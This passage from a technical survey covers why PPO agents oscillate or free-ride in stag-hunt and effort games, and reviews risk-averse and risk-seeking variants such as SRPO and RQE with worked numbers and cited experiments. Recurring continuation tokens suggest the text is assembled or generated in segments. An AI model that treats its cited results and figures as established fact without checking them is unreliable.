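Normalization is most harmful when the advantages contain little noise. If each shirker received the average payoff p instead of 1 or 0, the standard deviation would be about half the gap. Dividing by it would give a slope of about 2 whether the gap was 0.02 or 0.002, so the update would no longer depend on how close the policy was to 0.6.

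Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) argue in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that advantages should shrink as a policy approaches its optimum, so that updates fade out, and that dividing advantages by their standard deviation undoes this and magnifies estimation noise. When they trained a language model on 1,460 mathematics problems, the advantages stayed small and stable without normalization but grew with it. The two versions earned similar training rewards, but the one without normalization did better on held-out problems. *Muesli* (2021) notes that normalized advantages do not become small even when the policy is close to optimal, so its policy optimization method, which keeps a similar normalization, relies on learning rate decay for convergence.

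In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020), normalization raised performance on some simulated robot tasks and lowered it on others. The paper treats normalization as a step size that changes during training, since the standard deviation fell quickly on some tasks and rose slowly on others. *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* (2020) found that normalization hurt agents learning to navigate buildings. Based on the paper's tests, the likely reason was division by a small standard deviation early in training.

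The Adam optimizer has a similar effect. It divides each gradient by a running average of the gradient's recent size, so a small but steady gradient produces steps about as long as a large one. Adam also carries momentum from earlier steps. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, found that many epochs could still help PPO learn with the clipping range set to zero, which should have frozen the policy. They attribute this mainly to momentum, since the clip removes the gradient only after a probability ratio has passed the limit.

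### Two separate policies split instead

The swings around 0.6 depend on both players using the same policy. Suppose each player has its own network, and they start with work probabilities of 0.62 and 0.65. Every update still makes the better action 20% more likely.

| Update | Player 1 works | Player 2 works |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.620 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.544 | 0.580 |
| 2 | 0.653 | 0.696 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.635 |
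| 4 | 0.500 | 0.762 |
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.915 |

For three updates, the players' probabilities of working rise and fall together, while the difference between them grows by 20% per update. After the third update, player 1's probability is below 0.6 and player 2's is above it. Player 1 now does better by shirking because player 2 works often enough, while player 2 does better by working because player 1 doesn't. By the eighth update, player 1 never works and player 2 always does.

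Wang and colleagues prove the same for exponential weights: if two players start with different policies, one ends up working and the other shirking, whatever the step size. Sampling noise makes separately trained networks differ even if they start identical. Qu and colleagues trained pairs of separate IPPO agents in a small cooking game where moving costs the mover and the team shares the reward for delivering an onion. In all 30 runs, one agent avoided moving and let its partner do the work.

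Overshoot has a different effect in the stag hunt, where the payoffs push a shared policy away from 0.7, so a large step only gets it to joint Stag or joint Hare sooner. For two hunters with separate policies that start on opposite sides of 0.7, Wang and colleagues' guarantee of convergence requires a step size below 0.8. If both start on the same side, the guarantee holds for any step size. Lasting reversals in a stag hunt with a shared policy must therefore have another cause, most obviously noise.

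### How many episodes it takes to see the gap

In the stag hunt, Stag's average advantage over Hare is 10(q − 0.7), where q is the partner's probability of choosing Stag, and the variance of a Stag payoff is 100q(1 − q). Averaging over n Stag episodes gives a standard error of 10√(q(1 − q)/n). The gap equals one standard error when

n = q(1 − q) / (q − 0.7)².

| Partner's Stag probability | Average gain from Stag | Stag episodes for a gap of one standard error | For two standard errors |
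|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.2 | 504 | 2,016 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 75 | 300 |
| 0.80 | 1.0 | 16 | 64 |
| 0.90 | 2.0 | 3 | 9 |

These numbers include only episodes in which the agent chose Stag. An agent that chooses Stag half the time needs twice as many episodes in total.

Ganguly and colleagues describe the same problem using a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared gap divided by the variance. The formula for n is the reciprocal of this ratio. The ratio falls to zero at the indifference point, so the agent is most sensitive to chance where it has to decide whether to cooperate.

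When the policy is one standard error from the indifference point, the batch favors the wrong action about one time in six. For example, suppose two hunters share a policy that chooses Stag 75% of the time, and the batch contains 75 Stag episodes. If the batch favors Hare and the update runs to the clip limit, the probability of Hare rises from 0.25 to 0.30. The probability of Stag is then 0.7, the indifference point, where the next update is equally likely to go in either direction.

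In the stag hunt, this wandering should end by itself. Once the policy has drifted far enough from 0.7, a few episodes are enough to tell which action is better, and the payoffs push the policy to joint Stag or joint Hare. If a policy is still reversing near 0.7 late in training, something must be keeping it there. In the effort game with a shared policy, the payoffs bring the policy back to 0.6, where the gap is hardest to measure. At p = 0.62, the gap equals one standard error after about 590 shirking episodes, or roughly 1,550 episodes in all.

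Beukman and colleagues describe PPO's outer loop, which alternates between collecting data and updating the policy, as a form of noisy gradient ascent. If the steps are too large for the amount of noise, the policy moves back and forth around a good solution without converging. Larger batches reduce the noise, and smaller steps reduce the harm from each wrong update. The researchers tested this with one PPO agent controlling 512 simulated robots of different shapes, so no partner was learning. Agents trained on larger batches could take larger steps without stalling.

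### Exploring partners and outdated critics

A partner's exploration shrinks the gap and adds noise. Suppose the partner would choose Stag 80% of the time but picks at random in a fraction δ of episodes. Its actual Stag rate is then 0.8 − 0.3δ. At δ = 0.2, the rate is 0.74. The agent then needs about 120 Stag episodes, instead of 16, for the gap to equal one standard error. At δ = 1/3, the gap disappears.

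Ganguly and colleagues argue that a risk-neutral agent can't distinguish a partner's exploration from a lasting change in the partner's policy. An agent that reacts to exploration may cause the change it appeared to detect. Suppose both hunters choose Stag 80% of the time, and an unlucky batch lowers one of them to 76%. If the other has 100 Stag episodes in its next batch, the chance that those episodes make Hare look better rises from under 1% to more than 6%. An error by either hunter makes an error by the other more likely, and a lucky batch can move both back toward Stag.

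In Ganguly and colleagues' account, exploration destroys cooperation for good. They approximate the policy near the threshold as

p(t) = 0.7 + ε · exp(−λδt),

where ε is its initial lead, δ the partner's exploration rate and λ a constant that depends on the learning rate and payoffs. Below 0.7, they say, the collapse to Hare is irreversible. But this formula approaches 0.7 without ever crossing it, so something else, such as sampling noise, has to carry the policy over. Noise can also carry it back while it is still close.

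An outdated critic affects one-shot and longer games differently. After the partner changes, the critic's predictions still reflect the partner's old behavior. In a one-shot game, this adds the same error to every advantage. The error cancels if the action frequencies in the batch match the policy's probabilities, and normalization removes it in any case by subtracting the batch mean.

In longer games, PPO also uses the critic to predict what the next state is worth, and the errors in those predictions don't cancel. For example, in a stag hunt where the agent first walks to the stag or to the hare, the critic may have last been updated when the partner joined 80% of hunts, so it estimates that arriving at the stag is worth 3. If the partner now joins only 60%, arriving there is worth 1, less than the hare's 2. The agent keeps walking to the stag until the critic's estimate falls below 2,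 then switches to the hare, and by then the partner may have changed again.

*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains how such errors can build up. Predictions based on outdated predictions are biased towards the old policies, and the accumulated bias can make learning unstable, depending on the learning rate and how much the policies change.

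A delay of one update in the critic's predictions can make the policy swing or make its swings grow. Suppose each update of a shared effort-game policy removes a fraction k of its distance from 0.6. With an up-to-date critic, the policy starts to swing when k passes 1, and the swings grow when k passes 2. In a hypothetical longer version of the game, where the policy responds entirely to critic predictions that are one update old, these thresholds fall to 0.25 and 1. The run with raw advantages and 30 passes has k = 0.69, so it would approach 0.6 smoothly without the delay but swing with it. The run with normalized advantages and 15 passes has k = 1.12, so its swings would shrink without the delay but grow with it.

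Agents can rely less on the critic by giving more weight to the rewards they received. PPO controls this with a parameter λ, and at λ = 1 the estimated advantage contains no predictions for later states. In Qi and colleagues' single-agent tests, training with a modified PPO objective was stable at λ = 1 and unstable at 0.99. Limiting the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards made training stable at 0.99 too.

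### Mixed policies that don't oscillate

An entropy bonus can hold a policy's action probabilities at constant intermediate values throughout training, such as the 0.73 calculated earlier for a stag hunter with a fixed partner. A policy that regularly chooses both actions is therefore not necessarily oscillating.

When both players share a policy, the resting point also depends on their shared behavior. In the effort game with an entropy weight of 0.2, the resting point is p = 0.556, slightly below the indifference point. In the stag hunt, an entropy weight of 1 removes joint Stag as a resting point for a shared policy. The entropy bonus lowers the probability of Stag below the level at which Stag is worthwhile, and the policy ends up choosing Stag about once in a thousand episodes. The cooperation rate falls without reversing.

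The entropy bonus can also damp overshoot, because PPO recomputes it from the current policy at every gradient step, while the payoff estimates stay fixed for the whole batch. Even if each update in the effort game fully maximized payoff plus bonus, with no clipping, the swings would die out with an entropy weight above about 0.25 for raw advantages or about 0.8 for normalized ones. Single-agent PPO typically uses weights of up to 0.01, which are far too small for this.

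### PPO's instabilities without a partner

PPO can also become unstable when it trains alone, so instability in a run with two learners doesn't by itself show that their adaptation to each other caused it.

One such instability is policy churn, in which an update changes the policy in states outside the batch because one network produces the action probabilities for every state. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) identified it in agents that learn action values, and links part of it to switches between actions of similar value. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, report that the preferred action changed in about 10% of stored states after one ordinary update of such an agent. They argue that churn in the critic and churn in the policy reinforce each other, and that in PPO churn can push the policy beyond the limits clipping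 is meant to enforce. Penalizing changes on a separate batch of data reduced churn and improved learning in several kinds of algorithm.

Churn requires more than one state, so it can't explain swings in a one-shot stag hunt where the agents observe nothing. It can affect a repeated game where agents see the previous actions, or a game played on a map.

PPO's performance can also collapse. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained single PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks, with five runs per setting. Performance collapsed on three of the games and three of the robot tasks. More epochs per batch made the collapse happen sooner, but it happened at every number of epochs if training lasted long enough. Before the collapse, more and more units in the policy network stopped responding to the input. Afterwards, the network gave nearly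 the same, almost uniform action probabilities in every state, and it didn't recover.

Clipping failed to prevent this. Moalla and colleagues explain why using a network with only one working unit left, where raising an action's probability in one state also raises it in another. When the second state reaches its clip limit, its own data no longer raise the probability, but data from the first state still do. In their experiments, the probability ratios strayed furthest from the limits around the collapse. Penalizing changes in the network's internal signals between updates prevented collapse on two of the Atari games.

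In a cooperation experiment with two actions, a collapsed agent's near-uniform probabilities make it cooperate about half the time, which could easily be mistaken for a mixed strategy. In the stag hunt, the partner's best response to this is Hare, so one network's failure could end cooperation for both players.

Reward can collapse even with one epoch per batch. Qi and colleagues trained a language model this way, starting with problems it could already solve, and with standard PPO its reward rose and then collapsed. Training became stable when they limited the change in an action's probability instead of the ratio of new to old probability. PPO's ratio limit allows large absolute changes to actions that are already likely and only small ones to unlikely actions. This is also why the effort-game policy can rise by up to 0.12 but fall by only about 0.08 near 0.6.

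PPO agents can also stop improving far below the best possible return. Beukman and colleagues observed this in the experiment with 512 robots, using a PPO variant that holds the policy close to an average of its recent versions. With a weak hold, the updates and gradients stayed large while performance stalled. When they strengthened the hold on a stalled agent, it started improving again and reached the level of agents trained with the stronger hold from the start. When they weakened it on a good agent, performance fell to the lower plateau. For the agents with the weakest hold, no learning rate they tried, with or without decay to zero, made up for the oversized updates. The learning-rate decay that ended the swings in the effort game may therefore not be enough in larger tasks.

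They then applied their findings to Kinetix, a large collection of randomly generated physics puzzles. The usual PPO configuration stalled early and then got worse. Performance kept improving for up to a trillion steps when they ran more than a million copies of the environment in parallel, 512 times the usual number.

In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) studied PPO in the same puzzles under training schemes that choose new tasks according to the agent's current ability. The agent's learning therefore changes what it faces next, as it does with a learning partner, but no other agent is involved. On the harder sets of puzzles, the network's weights grew and the critic became worse at ranking situations by their eventual return. Capping the size of the weights and changing how the critic represents its predictions improved results with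 no extra experience. These experiments don't establish which symptom caused the poor performance.

Neither churn nor the collapse across states that Moalla and colleagues describe can occur in a one-shot matrix game without observations. Oversized steps, normalization and sampling noise can still affect an agent, even when its partner's policy is frozen.

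## Risk-sensitive variants of PPO and what they were shown to do

Risk-sensitive variants change PPO's objective, so they can shift or remove the equilibria that agents learn, whereas fewer passes, tighter clipping and larger batches change how PPO moves toward its objective. The variants differ in which uncertainty they penalize.

### Risk aversion toward returns

Return-level risk aversion replaces the expected return with a measure that also falls when outcomes vary widely or include very bad ones. One such measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes up to a chosen fraction. Against a partner who hunts the stag 80% of the time, half of the worst 40% of Stag outcomes are failures and half are successes, so the CVaR of Stag at that level is 0, well below Hare's payoff of 2.

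The entropic risk measure uses every outcome but gives bad ones more weight. For a random return X, it is

V(X) = −(1/τ) · ln E[exp(−τX)]

where τ is the degree of risk aversion. As τ approaches 0, V approaches the ordinary mean, and as τ grows, V approaches the worst possible outcome.

In the stag hunt with q = 0.8, a risk-neutral agent values Stag at 3. With τ = 0.2, the value is

−5 · ln(0.8e⁻¹ + 0.2e) ≈ 0.88,

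so the agent prefers Hare. In the effort game with q = 0.8, shirking is worth 0.8 on average. With τ = 2, its value is

−0.5 · ln(0.8e⁻² + 0.2) ≈ 0.59,

so the agent prefers to work, which pays a certain 0.6. The two settings of τ express the same attitude, because the good and bad outcomes lie 10 apart in the stag hunt and 1 apart in the effort game. A value of τ means little without the scale of the payoffs.

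| Game | Rule | Risk-neutral threshold | Risk-averse threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt (τ = 0.2) | Choose Stag if q is above | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Effort game (τ = 2) | Shirk if q is above | 0.60 | 0.81 |

The higher thresholds make cooperation harder to sustain in the stag hunt and free-riding harder to sustain in the effort game.

### An imagined worst-case partner

The entropic measure has a second form. The agent values an action as if its partner had moved to a more harmful policy q′, but every such move has a price:

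V = min over q′ of [ expected payoff against q′ + (1/τ) · KL(q′, q) ]

The KL divergence measures how far q′ is from the partner's real policy q. With two actions it equals q′ ln(q′/q) + (1 − q′) ln((1 − q′)/(1 − q)). In both examples above, the imagined partner cooperates only 35% of the time instead of 80%. Stag's average payoff against this partner is −1.49, and the scaled KL penalty adds 2.37, giving the 0.88 found above.

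Entropic value at risk (EVaR) sets a hard limit on the KL divergence instead of penalizing it. Ganguly and colleagues use a normal approximation to show that applying EVaR to returns raises the stag hunt's cooperation threshold, a result they call the "EVaR Paradox". Their algorithm, RATTL, instead shrinks the policy update when the partner is unpredictable.

A strategically risk-averse agent also assumes a worst-case partner, but only the partner's policy can be worse than expected. Suppose a hare were worth 0 or 4 with equal probability. An agent with return-level aversion of 0.2 would value it at 1.61, while a strategically risk-averse agent would value it at 2, because the partner cannot affect the hare's value.

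Return-level and strategic aversion also treat an agent's own randomness differently. Under strategic aversion, the agent averages over its own action probabilities before considering the worst partner, so it can hedge by mixing actions. In the effort game with τ = 2, a return-level agent switches from always working to always shirking when q passes 0.81. A strategic agent's best response changes gradually. The agent starts to shirk at q = 0.6, works 51% of the time at q = 0.8, and stops working altogether at 0.92.

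Strategic aversion also makes joint Stag harder to reach. With τ = 0.2, a strategic hunter chooses Stag only 27% of the time against a partner with q = 0.8. Two such hunters who share a policy and follow exact gradients must start with a Stag probability above 0.94 to reach joint Stag. The threshold is 0.87 with return-level aversion and 0.7 without any aversion.

### The risk-averse quantal response equilibrium

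A quantal response is a policy that picks better actions more often without always picking the best, and an entropy bonus with weight c produces one. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi introduced the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE) in 2025. In an RQE, every player's policy maximizes its strategically risk-averse payoff plus its entropy bonus, given the other players' actual policies. If τ and c both approach 0, the RQE becomes a Nash equilibrium. If c approaches 0 and τ grows without limit, each player ends up with the policy that has the highest guaranteed payoff against any partner. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) covers games with n players, where the equilibrium can be computed through an enlarged game with 2n players.

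Qu and colleagues use the effort game with c = 0.2 to show what τ does. With no risk aversion, the game has a symmetric equilibrium and two free-riding equilibria, in which one player works 88% of the time and the other 20%, as calculated earlier. As τ rises, the free-riding equilibria move toward the symmetric one and merge with it. Solving the equations shows that they merge at a τ of about 0.8, where both players work about 60% of the time. At τ = 10, both work 79% of the time.

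That change lowers the pair's total reward in training, from 1.38 for the free-riding pair to 1.28 at τ = 10, but it helps in cross-play. Two shirkers from different free-riding runs earn only 0.28 each when paired, while any two players from runs at τ = 10 still earn 0.64 each.

This result depends on the entropy bonus. If the partner works with certainty, any other policy has an infinite KL penalty, so the imagined partner also works with certainty and the agent can safely shirk at any τ. Against a partner who works 99% of the time, τ must exceed 4.2 before the agent has any reason to work. Risk aversion can therefore lose its effect once a pair's policies become nearly deterministic.

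### How SRPO turns this into PPO

Computing the worst-case partner exactly would mean solving a separate optimization problem at every update. Strategically Risk-Averse Policy Optimization (SRPO), the algorithm that Qu and colleagues built on IPPO, trains an extra network for it instead. Each agent gets its own adversary, which takes the partner's place during training. One iteration for one agent runs as follows:

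1. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its adversary.
2. The agent's critic estimates advantages from that batch.
3. Over several gradient steps, the agent maximizes PPO's clipped objective plus the entropy bonus. In the same steps, the adversary minimizes the agent's clipped objective plus 1/τ times the KL divergence between its own policy and the real partner's, and the critic fits the returns.

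The agent never plays with its real partner while collecting data. The partner affects training only through the KL term, which pulls the adversary toward the partner's current policy. When τ is close to 0, the adversary copies the partner and SRPO behaves like IPPO.

Without that pull, the adversary would learn to ruin the task. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage. In their example, the adversary has one action that gives both players −1 whatever the other player does, so it always picks that action and its partner learns nothing. They allow only adversaries whose policy is a best response to some possible partner. That rule would not help in the stag hunt, where the adversary could still choose Hare because Hare is a best response to a partner who hunts hare. In the effort game, it would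 allow an adversary that shirks, and training with that adversary teaches the agent to work.

SRPO doesn't remove the causes of oscillation described earlier. A two-player run now has four policies changing at once instead of two, and the new objective doesn't stop PPO from overshooting. In the effort game with a shared policy, τ = 2 and no entropy bonus, the resting point moves from 0.6 to 0.72. If the adversary always plays the exact worst case, each pass over a batch corrects about 2.7% of the remaining distance, compared with 2.3% in the risk-neutral example with raw advantages, so the policy starts to overshoot after 37 passes instead of 43.

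### What the theorems guarantee

Qu and colleagues prove two results about equilibria. The first covers games in which each player picks a continuous quantity, such as a force, and incurs a private penalty that grows with the square of that quantity. The shared reward is a concave quadratic function of the players' total. Within a range of τ where a well-behaved equilibrium exists, the expected shared reward strictly increases with τ.

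In one example, two robots push an object toward a target one unit away. With an entropy weight of 1, each robot pushes with an average force of 1/(3 − τ/2). At τ = 0, each pushes with an average force of 1/3, and the object stops a third of a unit short on average. When τ is positive, each robot plans for a partner who pushes less than the real one does, so both push harder.

The shared reward leaves out each robot's own effort. Apart from a constant, a robot's payoff after effort rises from −0.111 at τ = 0 (risk-neutral) to −0.100 at τ = 1, then falls toward −0.125 at τ = 2, the end of the range. Qu and colleagues call their result a "free-lunch" theorem, but in this example risk aversion leaves a robot better off than risk neutrality only up to about τ = 1.7.

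The second theorem covers two-player games with finitely many actions, a symmetric shared reward and the same private costs for both players. It defines the degree of free-riding as the difference between the players' expected costs. If τ is greater than C/δ², this difference is at most δ in every RQE, where C depends on the rewards, the costs and the entropy weight. Halving the bound δ therefore takes four times as much risk aversion.

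Players can put in equal effort while both putting in little. The stag hunt also belongs to this class of games, because it is equivalent to a game where the shared reward is 12 if both hunt the stag and 2 otherwise, and hunting the stag subtracts 7 from the hunter's payoff. When both hunt hare, neither free-rides, so the theorem allows that outcome at any τ.

A third result is that in two-player matrix games, gradient steps by the players and their adversaries converge to a unique RQE if the steps are small enough and 4cτm > 1, where m is the smallest probability that any action can have. This rules out cycling, but only under exact gradients and with enough entropy and risk aversion. With the settings used in the cooking game below, c = 0.1 and τ = 10, the condition would require every action to have a probability above 0.25, which is impossible with five actions.

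### SRPO against IPPO

Qu and colleagues measured the return of finished policies, both with partners from the same run and in cross-play. These scores indicate how well the policies perform and generalize to new partners, but not whether they reversed direction during training.

The first test was the cooking game in which every IPPO run ended with one free-rider, a small version of Overcooked, which is a common test of cooperation. The team earns 1 for picking up an onion and 10 for delivering it, and a player loses 0.2 for each move and 2 for each collision. Qu and colleagues also trained 30 SRPO pairs, again for about two million steps per run. They then tested the resulting agents in all combinations, known as cross-play, and averaged ten episodes per pairing. Cross-play often paired two of IPPO's free-riders, and those pairs failed. With SRPO, both players contributed, and returns were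 higher than IPPO's in training and barely changed in cross-play.

In this game, small values of τ left the free-riding in place. Above a threshold, the free-riding disappeared, and the gains held over a wide range of values. Varying only the entropy weight of IPPO did not produce reliable cross-play in the cooking game or in Tag, the next test, although earlier work had found that it helps in Hanabi. More random behavior therefore does not fully explain SRPO's advantage. SRPO also beat fictitious co-play, which trained an agent with a pool of 30 partners from ten self-play runs. Those partners had similar habits, and the agent learned to free-ride on them.

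In Tag, two chasers pursue a runner whose policy stays fixed. Qu and colleagues again trained 30 runs per algorithm. SRPO scored slightly lower than IPPO in training, but its score dropped much less when chasers played with a new teammate or against a new runner. Neither theorem applies to Tag, because the game has no private cost of effort.

In the warehouse test, four robots shared one policy, and an adversary took over a randomly chosen robot in each batch. Over ten runs per algorithm, SRPO matched IPPO with four robots and delivered far more with ten robots, where IPPO's robots often collided. IPPO's robots also shared one network, so the two methods differed less in how freely robots could take separate roles. The gain probably came more from handling unpredictable neighbors better than from removing free-riders.

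SRPO's cross-play scores also fell less than IPPO's in a reduced Hanabi with three colors and three ranks, based on ten runs each. The Hanabi runs used τ = 0.01, a thousandth of the value in the cooking game, so the same setting doesn't carry over between tasks.

In the last experiment, pairs of language models debated school mathematics problems over three rounds. Each model first answered alone, then revised its answer after reading both models' previous responses. Qu and colleagues trained four sizes of the Qwen model with each algorithm and counted a problem as solved only if both debaters finished with the correct answer.

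| Models paired (billions of parameters) | IPPO, % solved | SRPO, % solved | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 60.3 | 62.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 and 3 | 64.9 | 68.4 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 and 4 | 84.5 | 87.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.6 and 3 | 57.2 | 61.5 | 4.3 |
| 0.6 and 4 | 71.0 | 84.8 | 13.8 |
| 3 and 4 | 70.6 | 73.2 | 2.7 |

The 95% intervals for the gains all extend less than one point on either side. But each model was trained only once per algorithm, and the intervals cover five evaluation rollouts of that trained model. They measure how much the score changes when the same models debate again, not how much it would change if the models were retrained. The six rows also aren't independent, since they come from only four trained models per algorithm. One unlucky IPPO run with the 0.6-billion-parameter model would affect three of them.

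The debates show how SRPO might help. When exactly one model was right after the first round, SRPO pairs more often ended with both models right and less often with both wrong. SRPO models were 1.7 to 8.5 points more accurate than IPPO models when they debated an untrained model from another family. With the same number of interactions, SRPO takes about twice as long to train, so it used more computation in these comparisons.

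### A convergence guarantee from risk aversion

SRPO's experiments concern generalization. Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, ask whether risk aversion can make learning converge, a question more closely related to oscillation.

They treat a two-player game as a game with four players, the two agents and their two adversaries. Each agent and its own adversary have exactly opposed interests, and each adversary pays a penalty for straying from the real partner's policy. With suitable penalties, this larger game has a single equilibrium whenever

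16 · c₁ · c₂ · τ₁ · τ₂ > 1

where c₁ and c₂ are the weights on the agents' randomness. If both agents have the same settings, the product cτ must exceed 0.25. The payoffs don't appear in the condition, so an experimenter can satisfy it in any game by choosing how the agents behave.

A unique equilibrium can be a worse outcome for both players. In the stag hunt with an entropy bonus of weight 0.5 and KL as the penalty, two risk-neutral hunters who share a policy can settle at joint Stag, choosing it 99.7% of the time. When τ rises just above 0.2, that equilibrium disappears and only the one near joint Hare remains, so the hunters reliably converge to the outcome they both like less.

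For games with many states, Zhang and Mazumdar pair a fast actor with a slow critic. Standard actor-critic analyses assume a critic that keeps up with a slowly changing policy, and they rely on each policy step improving the return, which can fail when several agents are learning. Their method instead lets the policies settle near the risk-averse equilibrium for the critic's current predictions, moves the critic slightly, and repeats. Under their conditions, each round brings the predictions closer to a fixed point. With constant step sizes, the policies approach the equilibrium at a geometric rate until they reach an error proportional to the critic's step size, and the error goes to zero if the step sizes shrink suitably.

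The proof also requires that training keeps visiting every state and trying every action, that the penalties are smooth, and, for the KL penalty, that the discount factor is below a certain threshold. Unlike IPPO, the algorithm needs to know the partner's policy. In the experiments it is an off-policy actor-critic method, not a variant of PPO, so its guarantee does not extend to SRPO.

Their first experiment is the most direct test of cycling. An inspector decides whether to audit and an inspectee decides whether to comply. By the sign test for two-action games, these payoffs make exact learners circle. Gradient steps with neither risk aversion nor an entropy bonus failed to converge. With both added, the policies converged, and they did so faster at larger τ with the entropy weight fixed at 0.2. This comparison across τ isolates the effect of risk aversion. The failed run does not, because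 it also lacked the entropy bonus, and a large enough bonus alone can end the circling in matching pennies.

The second experiment is a gridworld in which each of two agents can walk to a shared cooperation corner or to its own defection corner. Each agent receives a reward of 2 per step if both cooperate. If only one cooperates, it receives 0.5 and the defector receives 3. If both defect, they receive nothing. An agent that enters its defection corner stays there until the episode ends.

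Zhang and Mazumdar trained risk-averse and risk-neutral versions of the same algorithm ten times each, and MAPPO and MADDPG (an off-policy method with centralized critics) five times each. The risk-averse reward curves converged faster and varied little between runs. The other curves were inconsistent, and they write that some risk-neutral runs "may never converge". They attribute this to the game's two symmetric equilibria, in which one agent defects and the other cooperates.

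Risk aversion helps here because of the structure of the game. Treated as a single decision, the game resembles the effort game, in that an agent gains by doing the opposite of its partner. With the settings used, τ = 5 and c = 0.2, the only equilibrium of that simplified game has both agents cooperating 92% of the time. Without risk aversion, one agent cooperates about 92% of the time and the other about 1%.

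The simplified game also casts doubt on the explanation for the unstable runs. Two exact learners would settle into one of the unequal equilibria, as in the effort game, rather than keep reversing. If a curve shows one agent's reward, two settled runs can differ by 2.5 per step because a different agent defects in each. The curves show reward averaged over 100 episodes, which can hide short reversals, and they don't show the policies directly. They are better evidence of more consistent reward across runs than of any effect on oscillation.

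The third experiment used a version of Tag with a fixed runner. Over five runs each, final reward averaged 36.7 for the risk-averse method (standard deviation 2.7), 35.5 for MAPPO (4.9) and 30.2 for MADDPG (9.5). The lead over MAPPO is about half its standard error, and with five runs the difference in spread could also be due to chance. Zhang and Mazumdar state that some of their experimental settings fall outside the condition for a unique equilibrium.

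### Expectiles in place of averages

PPO can also take account of risk without an adversary. *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces RPPO, which multiplies the critic's positive prediction errors by κ and its negative ones by 1 − κ before computing advantages. At κ = 0.5 it is ordinary PPO. Values below 0.5 give more weight to outcomes worse than the critic predicted, and values above 0.5 give more weight to better ones. As κ approaches 0 or 1, the critic's prediction approaches the worst or best possible outcome.

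This average is called an expectile. In the two games with q = 0.8 and κ = 0.25, Stag is worth 0.71 and shirking 0.57, so the agent again prefers Hare to Stag and working to shirking. RPPO responds to all uncertainty, including the environment's, so its risk aversion is return-level.

Jiang and colleagues first trained nine agents to reach a flag in a windy gridworld with water along the shortest route. Agents with κ from 0.2 to 0.4 took a long way around, and those with κ of 0.8 and 0.9 walked beside the water. The agent with κ of 0.1 was so cautious that it sometimes failed to reach the flag.

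Jiang and colleagues then trained populations of five agents with different values of κ on two competitive games, volleyball and sumo wrestling between simulated ants. The population's best agent won 64% of volleyball games and 67% of sumo matches against plain self-play, and 56% and 63% against a population that used ordinary PPO. They trained each method three times and evaluated only the best run, in 200 games per pairing, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. They measured winning and variety of play, but didn't test cooperation or measure oscillation.

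### Optimism as a taste for risk

If risk aversion harms cooperation in the stag hunt, the opposite attitude should help. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise by replacing the minimum in the worst-case formula with a maximum:

V = max over π′ of [ expected return under π′ − (1/β) · KL(π′, π) ]

Here π is the team's joint policy, and β takes the role of τ. The agent evaluates the team as if all agents, including itself, might shift to a better policy, with a penalty for shifting. In the entropic case, the policy gradient weights each action by exp(β · advantage), so good results count for much more than bad ones. As β approaches 0, the update becomes the usual policy gradient.

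Applying the formula to one hunter's payoffs with β = 0.2 lowers the stag hunt's indifference point from 0.70 to 0.48, so two untrained hunters who each choose Stag half the time start on the cooperative side. In the effort game, β = 2 lowers the indifference point from 0.60 to 0.36. Two players who share a policy would settle at 0.36 and leave the task undone 41% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues study games in which all agents receive the same reward, so free-riding never arises. The main danger in these games is that agents abandon a good joint action because their partners haven't learned it yet. On cooperative benchmarks, their optimistic algorithms coordinated more reliably than risk-neutral learners and earlier optimistic methods based on rules of thumb. The researchers measured success at coordinating and did not test PPO's clipped update.

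Agents can also be optimistic only while they explore. In *Learning Generalizable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Decentralized Multi-Agent General-Sum Games*, Liu, Guo and Fang (2022) give each agent a bonus for actions whose returns have a long upper tail, and shrink it during training so that it does not distort the final policy. In their ten-round stag hunt, agents get 2 each per round if both choose Stag, while a lone stag hunter loses 10 and a defector gets 1. In a single round, Stag is therefore the better choice only if the partner chooses it with probability above about 0.92. With five runs per method, their agents learned to cooperate in both this game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and did better than MAPPO and the other baselines. The curves show total reward in periodic tests, so they measure whether and how quickly the agents learned to cooperate.

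*Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that risk-seeking exploration reached the highest reward more often in a one-step cooperative game. However, constant risk-seeking was not generally better in longer games, where agents also have to exploit what they have already learned.

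## A stag hunt experiment in which PPO was reported to oscillate

The most direct published report of PPO oscillating in a cooperation game comes from Ganguly and colleagues. In their stag hunt, plain PPO ended up playing a mixture of Stag and Hare that they call volatile, while their modified version, RATTL, cooperated almost every time. They attribute the difference to how each algorithm handles an unpredictable partner. Part of their argument is convincing, but the experiment does not test it.

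### The argument about partner noise

Ganguly and colleagues study how to keep agents cooperating once they have started. In the workshop version of the paper, both hunters already choose Stag nearly always, but each one's behavior still varies because it explores and because its policy drifts as it learns. A risk-neutral agent near the indifference point can mistake its partner's exploration for a lasting move away from Stag, and its response can then cause one.

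Their argument is strongest on return-level risk aversion, which makes things worse by raising the cooperation threshold. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, derive the indifference point exactly for the entropic risk measure. With payoffs of 5, 2 and −5 and risk aversion τ, it is

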